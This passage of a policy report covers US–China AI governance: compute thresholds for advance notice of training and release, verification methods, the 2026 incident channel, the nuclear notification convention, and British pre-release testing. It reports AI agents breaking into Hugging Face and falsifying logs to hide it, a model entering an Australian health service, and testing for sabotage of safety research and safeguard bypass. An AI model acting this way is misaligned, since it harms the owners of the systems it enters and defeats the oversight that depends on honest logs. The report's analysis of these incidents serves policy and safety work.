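| $10^{25}$ FLOP | About 3 days | EU AI Act |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | About 29 days | US order of 2023, California |
| $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP | About 145 days | A much larger run, used here for comparison |

At this speed, a notice deadline counted from when training crosses the threshold would come too late. A developer that crossed the European threshold on the third day and gave notice two weeks later would already have used almost six times the threshold amount. Notice of training therefore has to be based on plans, as it mostly is under the European rule, but a plan is much harder for a rival to observe than a running data centre.

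Better methods also let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor $g$ each year, the compute needed falls to a tenth of the original in $\ln 10/\ln g$ years. An ability that first needed $10^{26}$ FLOP would need $10^{25}$ after about two years if efficiency triples each year, or after about 15 months if it improves sixfold. Both figures assume that the rate is steady and that the compute needed for the dangerous ability falls as fast as it does for general ones.

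Governments could lower the threshold every year to keep up. At the threefold rate, it would fall to $10^{24}$ FLOP after about four years, and a cluster of 3,000 such chips could reach that in ten days. Far more companies would then have to file, mostly for unremarkable models. A fixed threshold can still be useful if the aim is to warn a rival about the first system with some new ability, since the first one usually takes a great deal of compute. It works badly for tracking how the ability spreads afterwards.

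### Choosing the trigger and writing the notice

A measured ability is in principle a more sensible trigger than compute, because compute does no harm by itself. But developers can measure an ability only after much of the training is done, and the American test is classified. A secret threshold is nearly useless between two governments, because Beijing could not tell whether Washington had broken its promise or had found that a model scored below the threshold. For the domestic version of this problem, De Mooy suggests a remedy modelled on encryption export controls, under which the government published the key lengths that required a licence but kept its assessment methods secret. Developers could use a public screen of compute or ability to see when a review applies, while the detailed tests stayed classified, and two states could use the same arrangement.

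The third possible trigger is a planned release, which is the easiest to define and check but does not cover internal use. A workable promise might therefore use compute to decide which models require notice, the planned release to set when notice is due, and measured abilities to determine what the notice includes.

The American order allows a company to approach its own government 30 days before it gives outside partners access. Officials could then spend two or three weeks testing the model, and the other government could receive its notice a week before the public release. A longer warning would give defenders more time, but more of the notices would be wrong, because companies often move release dates.

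The notice has to go to an office that can understand it. Lee and Hedlin point out that the main American testing agency has a budget of only $15 million a year, and China has no equivalent. The sender should assume that the other side's intelligence services will read the notice, whoever receives it. A confidentiality clause would mainly keep the notice from the press and rival companies, and companies may worry about them more than about spies.

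An invented notice before a release could look like this:

| Field | Sample entry | What the other government learns |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company, and the agency that vouches for the notice | Which company to watch, which matters only if it is an obscure one |
| Event and dates | Public release between 10 and 24 March | When to have defenders ready, and when to bring forward a competing product |
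| Training compute | Between $10^{26}$ and $10^{27}$ FLOP | The rough scale of the model |
| Abilities of concern | Above the agreed level for cyberattacks, below it for biology | Which defences to prepare, and roughly how useful the model would be as a weapon |
| Form of access | Paid service, trained parameters not published | Whether the developer could still withdraw the model |
| Contact and updates | A duty officer, with a new notice if any entry changes | Almost nothing |

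The compute entry gives a tenfold range, and the notice omits training dates, so that the other side cannot calculate the size of the sender's computing cluster. If the sender stated exactly $10^{26}$ FLOP and a training time of 29 days, the other side could divide the first by the second, get $4\times10^{19}$ operations a second, and infer a cluster of about 100,000 chips.

The entry on abilities is the most useful to a defender and the most sensitive. A government could tick a box without attaching the test results, since sharing them would raise the further problem of letting a rival judge the tests. The form of access matters because China relies on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and nobody can recall after release.

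### What an outsider could check

If a model were released publicly without notice, the other government would know at once, although the two governments might argue about whether the model was large enough to require notice. A promise to give notice of training runs is harder to check, and each available method can verify only part of it.

*Chip records* can indicate an upper limit on what a country could train. If inspectors knew where every advanced chip was, they could add up the capacity of each site. Sales records don't show this, because buyers resell chips and smugglers hide them. Hashim and colleagues report that in December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of the company's chips to China through a firm called Megaspeed, and he said he had been unaware of it. A government using such records to check a rival would face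 the same gaps, and would also have to account for the growing stock of chips that China makes itself.

*Power use* is more reliable for ruling out a large training run than for proving one. If each chip in the cluster, with its share of cooling and networking, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the whole cluster needs about 140 megawatts. A site with the same chips that never draws more than 10 megawatts could run about 7,000 of them and would need some 13 months to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP, so a monitor could rule out a secret one-month run of that size there. At the large site, the meter readings would look much the same whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. The developer could also split the run between several sites, so monitors would have to read the meter at every one.

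*Satellite images* show a data center's building, cooling equipment and electrical substation, from which analysts can estimate how much power the site can draw. The images also reveal that a country is building a data center, often a year or more before it can train AI systems there.

*Cooperative monitoring* is meant to establish what the chips are computing. In a 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a kind of fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later hand over a record of the run, and an inspector would repeat a few randomly chosen parts of the run to see whether they produced the saved fingerprints. The inspector could then confirm that the chips had done the declared work without watching all of it.

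Research since then has added alternatives, but none is ready for use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI development. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as through whistleblower programmes. If each misses different kinds of cheating, a cheater has to defeat them all. But according to the paper, many of the technologies do not yet exist or have never faced serious attempts to defeat them.

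At least three things remain unproven. Nobody has shown that a monitoring device would survive months in a building that a hostile state controls. Recomputation requires the inspector's chips to closely reproduce the developer's results, which is harder because of tiny rounding differences between machines. Developers now do much of their training by having a model make long attempts at tasks and rewarding the successful ones. From outside, much of this looks like ordinary customer use, so a monitor that could once have distinguished training from customer use may no longer be able to.

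Security concerns also limit verification, as in Coe and Vaynman's model. A device good enough to recognise a training run might also reveal how the run works, which is what the developer most wants to hide. For now, states could verify a promise to announce releases and partly verify one to declare very large data centres, but they could not confidently verify a promise to announce every large training run.

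### Who has proposed what

Few writers in 2025 and 2026 have proposed advance notice by itself. It mostly appears inside weaker or much stronger schemes.

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander come fairly close to proposing advance notice in their July 2026 commentary for Brookings. They want a regular exchange of technical methods, including ways to assess a model's risks before release, and would perhaps add a commitment to make contact between meetings when something "extraordinary or urgent" happens. A model with startling new abilities would fit that description even before it had harmed anyone. They oppose a negotiated deal because trust is too low and China would see pressure on its open models as an attempt to hold back its companies. Instead, each side would tell the other what it was doing because it thought doing so was wise, without demanding anything in return.

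In passages that Brookings quotes, the former American official Chris McGuire calls for talks aimed at agreements that would place some constraints on China's development of AI and modest ones on American capabilities. Each side would need advance notice to see whether the other was staying within the limits, as well as verification that does not yet exist.

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) proposes an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns as they develop. A government could use the line to report a worrying test result before a model is released, although this is not strictly advance notice because no planned event triggers a call. The paper also proposes a working group in which each side explains how it uses testing and restrictions to slow development when necessary. Its main reason is that research on controlling AI needs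 time. It adds that the Chinese Communist Party probably fears an American laboratory rushing out an uncontrollable model more than it fears its own companies, which would give Beijing a selfish reason to want information.

A draft treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 goes much further than a limited commitment. It would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, which would make the largest current models illegal, and have states declare and monitor runs above $10^{22}$. Scher and his colleagues want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence before it is safe, and they treat notice as a way to enforce the ban. Their system of declarations also shows what a full inventory of training would involve.

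China has responded coolly to American requests. In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, the state broadcaster CCTV asked whether Washington should investigate its own companies, publish its rules and submit them to outside audits before asking China "to restrict model releases and disclose risks". The think tank replies that this condition is already mostly met, citing state investigations of OpenAI and audits that will start in Illinois in 2028. This overstates what Washington has done, because the federal framework remains secret.

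The order of the necessary steps is less controversial. Paul Triolo, in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both governments first need domestic systems that make companies report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling each other. The same order would apply to notice of a release, and neither country has completed the first step.

### Whether notice would help

Supporters expect advance notice to reduce surprises. In September, Treasury Secretary Bessent defended the incident proposal as a move "from opaque to more transparency" (quoted by Lonergan), and the same reasoning applies at least as well to releases. Officials who learn from the news that a rival's model can break into their networks may suspect that the rival's government intended this. A routine message the week before makes it easier for them to see the release as an ordinary product launch.

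Notice could also give defenders time, but Anthropic's Mythos model shows that a date alone does little to help them. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos had found unknown weaknesses in widely used software and that the company would not release the model publicly. It gave defenders early access through a scheme that grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. No Chinese institution was among them, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, according to Brookings. Anthropic released a version with safeguards on 9 June.

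A press release thus gave China two months' warning, but its banks and power companies did not have the list of weaknesses. A formal notice would have added nothing in that case unless it included advice on what to repair. Notice would be more useful before an unannounced release, especially of an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw, and the United States would then gain most from it.

The argument about worst-case planning is better than it first appears, because much of the benefit comes on days when no notice arrives. Suppose that Chinese officials put the chance at 20% that an American company will release a model with dangerous new hacking abilities in the next month. If they believe that Washington would announce nine in ten such releases in time, silence lowers their estimate to

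$$\frac{0.2\times0.1}{0.2\times0.1+0.8}\approx 2.4\%$$

If they believe that it would announce only half, the estimate falls only to about 11%, so an unreliable notice system would do little to change their position. A reliable one would let them stop preparing for a threat that is probably not coming, but a government with no legal power over its companies will find it hard to provide one.

Opponents say that notices would help spies. A notice that a company is about to finish a powerful model shows a foreign intelligence service where to look and when. This is a strong objection to notice of training, which could reveal months of undisclosed work. It is much weaker against notice a week before release, because spies already watch the famous companies and by then have had months to steal the model. Notice could still do real harm to a small laboratory that spies had not been watching.

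Notice might also speed up the race. Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause because China would not, and a government that thinks this way could respond to news of a very large training run by ordering a larger one. On the cluster described above, a run of $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP takes about five months, which is long enough for a rival to respond. Supporters can reply that secrecy also speeds up the race, since officials who know nothing tend to assume the worst. Nobody has evidence on which effect is larger. The objection is much weaker for notice given shortly before release, because a rival can do little in a week except rush out a nearly finished model.

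Sabotage is a more serious worry. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state which sees a rival seeking AI dominance can be expected to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or even by striking data centres. If they are right, announcing a large training run would alert rivals while an attack could still disrupt it. Leaving out the location would help only a little, since few sites are big enough. Notice of release is also far safer in this respect, because the training is over and the developer has copies of the model. The risk of sabotage is serious enough that no state should begin by promising notice of its largest runs.

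Companies have their own reason to resist, because a foreign government might pass their release dates on to the companies it favors. Wide date ranges and short lead times reduce the damage, and the American order already provides for terms on confidentiality and intellectual property. But those terms protect developers only against leaks by their own government. An American developer would have little recourse if a Chinese ministry told a Chinese competitor, and Chinese developers would face the same risk from the American government. The objection is fair, but the risk is tolerable, at least for companies that announce their products weeks ahead anyway.

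The hardest objection to answer is that notice tied to public release comes too late. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July 2026 that models they were using internally had hacked outside websites. A promise to announce public releases would have given no notice of either model before the hacking. Internal use also matters more as companies use AI to build its successors, since a developer could keep its best model to itself for months and use it to get further ahead.

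Governments could make internal deployment a trigger for notice. Several American proposals address internal use. The SAFE bill would have officials test models before companies use them internally. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has drafted a framework that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). If such rules became law, Washington would at least know about this work, whether or not it told Beijing. A promise to share the information would still be far harder to check than a promise about releases. It would also cover the work that companies and governments most want to hide, so the most tempting breaches would largely be undetectable.

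Models also improve after the main training run, as developers train them further, connect them to new tools or let them work longer on each problem. A model that gave no cause for concern in March may be able to break into networks by June. California's law counts the compute spent on later training towards its threshold, so it covers some of these improvements, but not gains from better tools, which may need hardly any extra training. A duty to update the notice whenever a model reaches another agreed level of ability would cover more, provided that someone keeps testing models after their release. Even so, outside users sometimes discover an ability before the developer does, in which case neither government could have given advance notice of it.

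## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, after more than two years of interrupted talks between their governments, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI incidents. The channel is for incidents that a warning before release does nothing about, such as a model breaking into a network while its developer is still testing it.

### From Geneva to New York

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and China Daily reported that both sides called them "constructive". Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, and the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the dialogue as another way to steady the relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while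 Washington saw it as a specialised forum for managing risk.

Brookings calls the meeting a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says both teams lacked institutions with technical capacity and authority over the most advanced models. Both accounts can be right if the Americans knew the subject well but ran no agency that tests models or regulates companies.

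In August 2024, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, met the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. China's account of the meeting pointed to a second round of talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024), but that round never took place. Neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department's technology envoy remained after Trump took office in January 2025. Asia Society attributes the channel's end to staffing, since no agency with a stake in the talks was left to continue them.

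AI came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson announced that the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Asia Society noted that the US government issued no matching statement. Bessent did say he doubted there would be any such talks if China were ahead in AI (The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

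This time trade negotiators led the talks. According to an analysis from Fudan University, the choice was practical because the trade teams already met often, but it was likely to pull the AI talks towards trade matters such as export controls. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) had described the planned talks as the first official ones devoted only to AI since Trump's return. Instead, they were part of a day of trade consultations, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered AI in a single sentence at the end.

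Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line for AI incidents, and that he hoped they would reach a shared view of the main risks, including runaway agents and non-state actors (信報's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*). In the same interview he answered questions about a trade truce due to expire on 10 November. A channel run by the trade teams gets regular meetings, but a tariff dispute could also shut it down.

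### What the two governments wrote

The White House published its account of the Washington summit late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a passage from each.

| Point | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
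| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By" November 2026 | "In" November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

The two passages are so similar that officials evidently negotiated them together. The names differ because Trump dislikes the word "artificial". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the White House also said the leaders had chosen "super intelligence" for the emerging technologies the arrangement covers. Read strictly, that wording could exclude an accident with an older, weaker model, though nothing suggests that American officials intend this.

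More importantly, both texts commit the governments to setting up a channel but not to using it, so a government that never sent a message would still have kept its word. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, immediately pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report or what kind of notice either side would give.

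VOA reports that Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official who wants talks aimed at real constraints, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US–China relations allow.

### Shenzhen, and where the leaders stand

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for each side to alert the other to serious incidents. He also expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing models before release and warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). EconoTimes noted that China's public summary did not list those areas of work.

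The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent reported an understanding on human involvement in military decisions, but he and the Chinese readouts added little about the channel.

Trump's position on AI rules shifted during the year, but not consistently in one direction. In September he dismissed talk of an existential threat as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, and at the White House summit he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. He later spoke of "moderate regulations". In Shenzhen he told the Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that people have to watch (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). These statements are consistent if he accepts some rules at home but none from an international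 body.

Xi's language changed less. In Washington he proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue and jointly guard against misuse of AI. In Shenzhen, according to the Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he told Trump that they should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". He has not offered to slow AI development. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the industry in September to pace its development, Chinese leaders and state-backed media called this fearmongering meant to give the United States an advantage, ChinaTechNews reported.

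An incident channel suits both leaders because it does not slow AI development in either country. It also does not require them to agree on who should write the rules, which Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) identifies as their biggest disagreement.

The two sides then set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November and prepared it through the trade mechanism, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Their teams had discussed the agenda and participants several times. The announced date is only weak evidence that the talks took place, because the second round promised in 2024 did not. If the talks went ahead, the two sides had 17 days to produce something for their leaders to announce at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 December.

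Washington had planned the G20 summit in Miami largely as a backdrop for another Trump–Xi meeting, Patrick reported in July (*G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, 2026). Around the start of December, Trump told Fox News that Xi would come (AiF, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). On 4 December he said only that China and Russia would be represented "in some way", according to the Greek site MyPortal. Xi may therefore send someone else, and a lower-ranking official would be less able to settle the open questions about the channel.

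### What remains undecided

Analysts differ on which incidents would trigger an alert. Industry analyst Paul Triolo suggested to VOA that the likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a narrower trigger, limited to serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger could produce an alert every week if agents keep behaving as they did in 2026, whereas Chan's would produce none until an incident had caused serious harm.

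Proposals also differ on how to handle deliberate attacks. Melanie Sisson would divide incidents into research accidents and deliberate attacks that use AI. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* would exclude clearly hostile acts by a state and limit the channel to shared risks such as malfunctions, theft by third parties and loss of control. That exclusion is sensible when the cause is known, since no government will report its own espionage to a rival. But the channel is most useful in the first hours, when the victim can't tell an accident from an attack. It would therefore have to accept reports of incidents whose cause is unknown and pass them elsewhere once the cause is established.

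Triolo thinks the channel needs dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions. Asia Society describes a gap in both countries between the people who understand the models and the people with authority to make decisions. In Washington, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, knows the most about testing advanced models but has no regulatory power. The NSA has expertise and influence, but as a spy agency it would be an awkward contact for Beijing. Bessent has influence with the president but only a small staff. In Beijing, no single body is in charge, and the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the security services and the Foreign Ministry all have a claim to the role.

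The office that receives incident reports needs staff who can interpret a server log and reach a minister at any hour. Sisson says that news of an incident involving nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. Neither a trade negotiator nor a standards laboratory has an obvious way to alert a leader in the middle of the night.

A requirement to give notice within 24 hours means little until the two sides agree on when the 24 hours begin. They could begin when the incident happens, when the company discovers it or when the government hears of it. Governments will prefer the last option because it sets the only deadline they can be sure of meeting.

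A government that receives an alert might only acknowledge it, or it might ask questions, request logs, or expect the sender to shut the system down and confirm the shutdown. Without an agreed sequence of steps, an alert could make matters worse, since a government that hears "one of our agents may be in your power grid" and then nothing for six hours will start to prepare for an attack.

### Twelve weeks in Australia

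On 18 June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient or client records, according to EconoTimes. The company learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

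Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an American attack. Suppose the same thing had happened to a health database in China, with the channel already running and a rule that each government must pass on an alert within a day of hearing about it. The time until Beijing got the message is the sum of three delays:

$$T = T_d + T_c + T_g$$

$T_d$ is the time the company takes to discover the incident, $T_c$ the time it takes to tell its own government, and $T_g$ the time that government takes to tell the other. With the Australian dates, $T_d$ was between 44 and 74 days, depending on when in August the company found out, and $T_c$ was between 10 and 40 days. The rule would limit $T_g$ to one day, so an American government that complied fully would still not have alerted Beijing until 11 September.

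The channel governs only the last of the three periods that make up the 85-day total. A domestic law that gave companies three days to report would have cut that total to between 48 and 78 days. Most of the remaining time passed before the company noticed what its model had done, so a duty to monitor agents and read their logs promptly might reduce the delay more than any clause in the US–China agreement.

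American law would probably not have required OpenAI to report the access. California gives large developers 15 days after discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger. The definition mostly requires that death, bodily injury or a catastrophe has occurred. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's law will allow only 72 hours. Neither state has to tell the federal government in time for it to alert China.

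| Trigger | Would the Medicare access have counted? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access by an agent in the other country (Triolo) | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | No |
| California's "critical safety incident" | Probably not, since nobody was hurt |

In October, a US government task force demanded incident reports from AI companies. That addresses $T_c$ if the demand covers near misses as well as accidents with victims. Congress has not made such reporting a requirement under federal law, so a later administration could drop it as easily as Trump dropped Biden's reporting order.

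China would have less trouble obtaining reports if it decided to ask for them. Since November 2025, its rules have required network operators to report larger cyber incidents to the authorities within hours. But those rules mainly apply to victims of intrusions, so they might not cover a Chinese developer whose AI agent broke into a system abroad.

The victim of an AI incident sometimes learns of it before the developer does. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide the break-in, VOA reported. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not realize until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August. If the platform had been Chinese, Beijing would have had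 four days to look for a culprit on its own, with American servers as the main clue and false logs to mislead it.

This is a reason for the two governments to use the channel to ask questions as well as to admit responsibility. A Chinese official could ask whether an AI system was American, and an American office with the power to ask every large developer could find out. OpenAI might have recognised its agents sooner if somebody had shown it the traces.

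### The nuclear accident convention of 1986

States already have a treaty for telling each other about accidents in a dangerous industry, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not acknowledge the accident publicly until the evening of 28 April, after alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant had revealed it. The convention opened for signature that September and entered into force a month later. The United States and China are both parties to it.

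*Its trigger* is an actual or likely release of radioactive material that has crossed a border, or may cross one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The treaty gives no number for "significance", so the state that has the accident is the first to judge whether it meets that test. The treaty also covers accidents at privately run facilities, because it applies to anyone under a state's jurisdiction or control. An AI agreement would need the same clause.

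The state reports in two stages. It must "forthwith" tell the countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), what happened, when and where. It then supplies details as it learns them, including the suspected cause, the size and composition of the release, the weather and what it is doing to protect people nearby. A government can therefore send the first message before it understands the accident. Each state also names a contact point that must be reachable at any hour.

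*The exemption* covers nuclear weapons. States may report accidents involving these weapons but do not have to, although all five recognised nuclear powers said at the time that they would. AI systems do not divide as cleanly into civilian and military. The two governments could still exempt systems under military command, and would lose little by doing so because neither would report incidents involving them anyway.

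States have a mixed record of reporting under the convention. Japan kept the IAEA informed after the Fukushima accident of March 2011, but its neighbours complained the next month that it had released contaminated water into the sea without telling them first. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant. Russia denied that the plant was the source, and no state reported a release. The convention has no inspectors and no penalty for failing to report.

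A state that hides a radiation leak usually gets caught, because the wind carries radioactive material to other countries' detectors. This gives states some reason to comply with the convention even without enforcement. An AI agent that copies a few files from a foreign server and leaves may not set off any alarm. States can therefore use the convention as a model for wording an AI alert, but it is a poor guide to how often they will send one.

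Governments agreed on the treaty's text within five months of Chernobyl, after decades without such a treaty. The United States and China deserve credit for having an AI channel before a comparable accident, but the lack of such an accident also explains why nobody has felt pressed to fill in the details.

### Would anyone answer, and would anyone believe it?

The most common objection to such a channel is that China does not answer calls in a crisis. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call for a week, though the two countries had agreed on a leaders' hotline the year before. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, and the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach officials who would not return his calls. When an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon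 in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart.

In each of these cases, the Americans wanted a conversation before the Chinese leadership had decided what to say. An official who answers too early risks taking a position his superiors reject, and refusing a call is also a way to show anger. But an AI alert, like a missile launch notice, can be a written message that is useful once somebody reads it, even if nobody replies. The objection remains strong for anything beyond the first message, such as a request to confirm that an intruding agent has stopped.

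Practice might also help. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing forum modelled on the maritime consultations in which American and Chinese officers have discussed dangerous encounters at sea since 1998. They argue that such forums last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. Logogram also recommends routine exchanges between emergencies, so that the people at each end know the system and each other. The maritime talks are not an entirely reassuring model, because China cancelled them in August 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they resumed only in 2024.

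Another objection is that a government could attack on purpose and report an accident to gain time. As on the military line that Jiang proposes, the caller could back up the claim by stopping the agent or helping to remove it. Meanwhile, the victim can disconnect the affected machines at once, whoever sent the agent. The alert should delay only retaliation, which seldom has to happen within hours. A government would also have more to lose by lying after repeated use of the channel, because a single false alert would destroy the credibility of, say, 30 earlier honest ones.

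Using the channel to gather intelligence is harder to prevent. If the United States reports that an agent may have entered a Chinese network and Beijing asks which one, the Americans learn that Chinese defenders missed it. An alert also reveals to a rival what the model can do and how long the company took to notice. If it names the flaw the agent used, the recipient can repair its own systems and then use the same flaw to attack somebody else's. Triolo told VOA that the durability of the channel would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

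The two governments could reduce the exposure by limiting what they share in the first exchange. The sender would give the affected address, the time and whether the agent is still running, and the recipient would confirm only that the message had arrived. They could share technical details later in the cases that need them. Chan likewise thinks that cooperation might begin with limited, non-sensitive technical information. Some information would still leak, but much less than an inspector in a data centre would learn.

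Reluctance to admit fault is the most serious objection because it affects both companies and governments. A company that reports an intrusion invites lawsuits and investigations. Bessent said in September that OpenAI's management, "not a group of agents", was to blame for the Hugging Face incident, and that laboratories must answer for what they do. He was right about responsibility, but his statement gives managers a reason to look less closely at the logs. Aviation has a partial remedy. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA runs, and the regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly. A similar rule could protect an AI company that reports an incident within the deadline, while keeping the full penalty for one that hides it.

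For governments, the reasoning behind missile notices also applies to AI incidents, because silence could provoke a dangerous reaction. Officials in either country might mistake an unexplained intrusion into a hospital or a power grid for the start of an attack. Tsinghua CISS warns of this danger, as does a Tsinghua scholar quoted in AI Safety in China. She favours incident communication over a "sweeping cooperation framework", which she thinks is unrealistic.

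But a reaction is likely only if the victim notices the incident. If an AI agent enters and leaves a system undetected, its government has no such motive to report it and can hope that nobody finds out. The channel should therefore work best for incidents that the other side has already seen and needs help to interpret. It will probably miss many undetected incidents, although both countries could learn the most from these about how their models misbehave before anyone is hurt.

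In October 2026 a group of scientists proposed an international registry of AI incidents. It could accept reports months after an incident, with company names removed, and researchers could use them to look for failures that recur across developers. The registry would not help an official who must decide within hours whether an intrusion is an attack, so it could complement the US–China channel but not replace it. It would also be open to countries outside the US–China arrangement. Neither power promised in the September agreement to tell other countries anything, although incidents can affect them too. In June, OpenAI's model entered an Australian government portal.

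## British testing of unreleased American models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests American models before their developers release them, to look for dangerous abilities early. An incident channel, by contrast, helps only after an AI system has caused trouble. AISI is the clearest working example of one state's body examining another state's models, though the conditions for independent testing are favourable because the two countries are close allies.

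### How the institute gets its models

The British government set up AISI in November 2023. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so taxpayers fund it and a minister is responsible for it. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models.

The UK AI Security Institute cannot require any developer to give it access to a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that the institute depends on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. OpenAI and Anthropic give it access under voluntary arrangements. Google DeepMind extended its agreement with the institute in December 2025, and Microsoft began a partnership with it in May 2026.

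Each company also decides how much to show testers. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models for a tendency to sabotage safety research. The testers could read all the reasoning the three Anthropic models wrote while working through a problem, but they did not have this access for OpenAI's GPT-5. Such reasoning can help testers tell whether a model misunderstood a rule or knowingly broke it.

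The institute tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks, help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or act for long periods without supervision. It also tries to break the safeguards that developers add. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the time testers needed to find a general way round the safety rules rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. Testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

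The institute often tests a model's abilities with its safeguards switched off. The results then show what someone who stole the model could do with it, or what the model might do if its safeguards failed, rather than what an ordinary customer could get from the public version.

No law sets a minimum test period, so the company decides how long the institute gets. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given outside testers only days with some new models, compared with months for GPT-4. A few days is little time for the hardest tests. In one test the institute published in December 2026, the median successful attack by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours. Twelve such runs one after another would take about three weeks. Testers can run them side by side, but they still need time to study what the model did.

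The institute publishes selected results in blog posts, technical reports and a regular report on trends, and it offers its testing software, Inspect, for free. Its report on a model can appear weeks after the model's release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and summarised the British findings in a document published that day. The institute published its own report on 28 September.

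The institute has no power to stop a release either, so British testing is a confidence-building measure, not a limit. OpenAI knew of the troubling findings about Astra and released the model anyway, with safeguards that the tested version lacked.

### An attack in 32 steps

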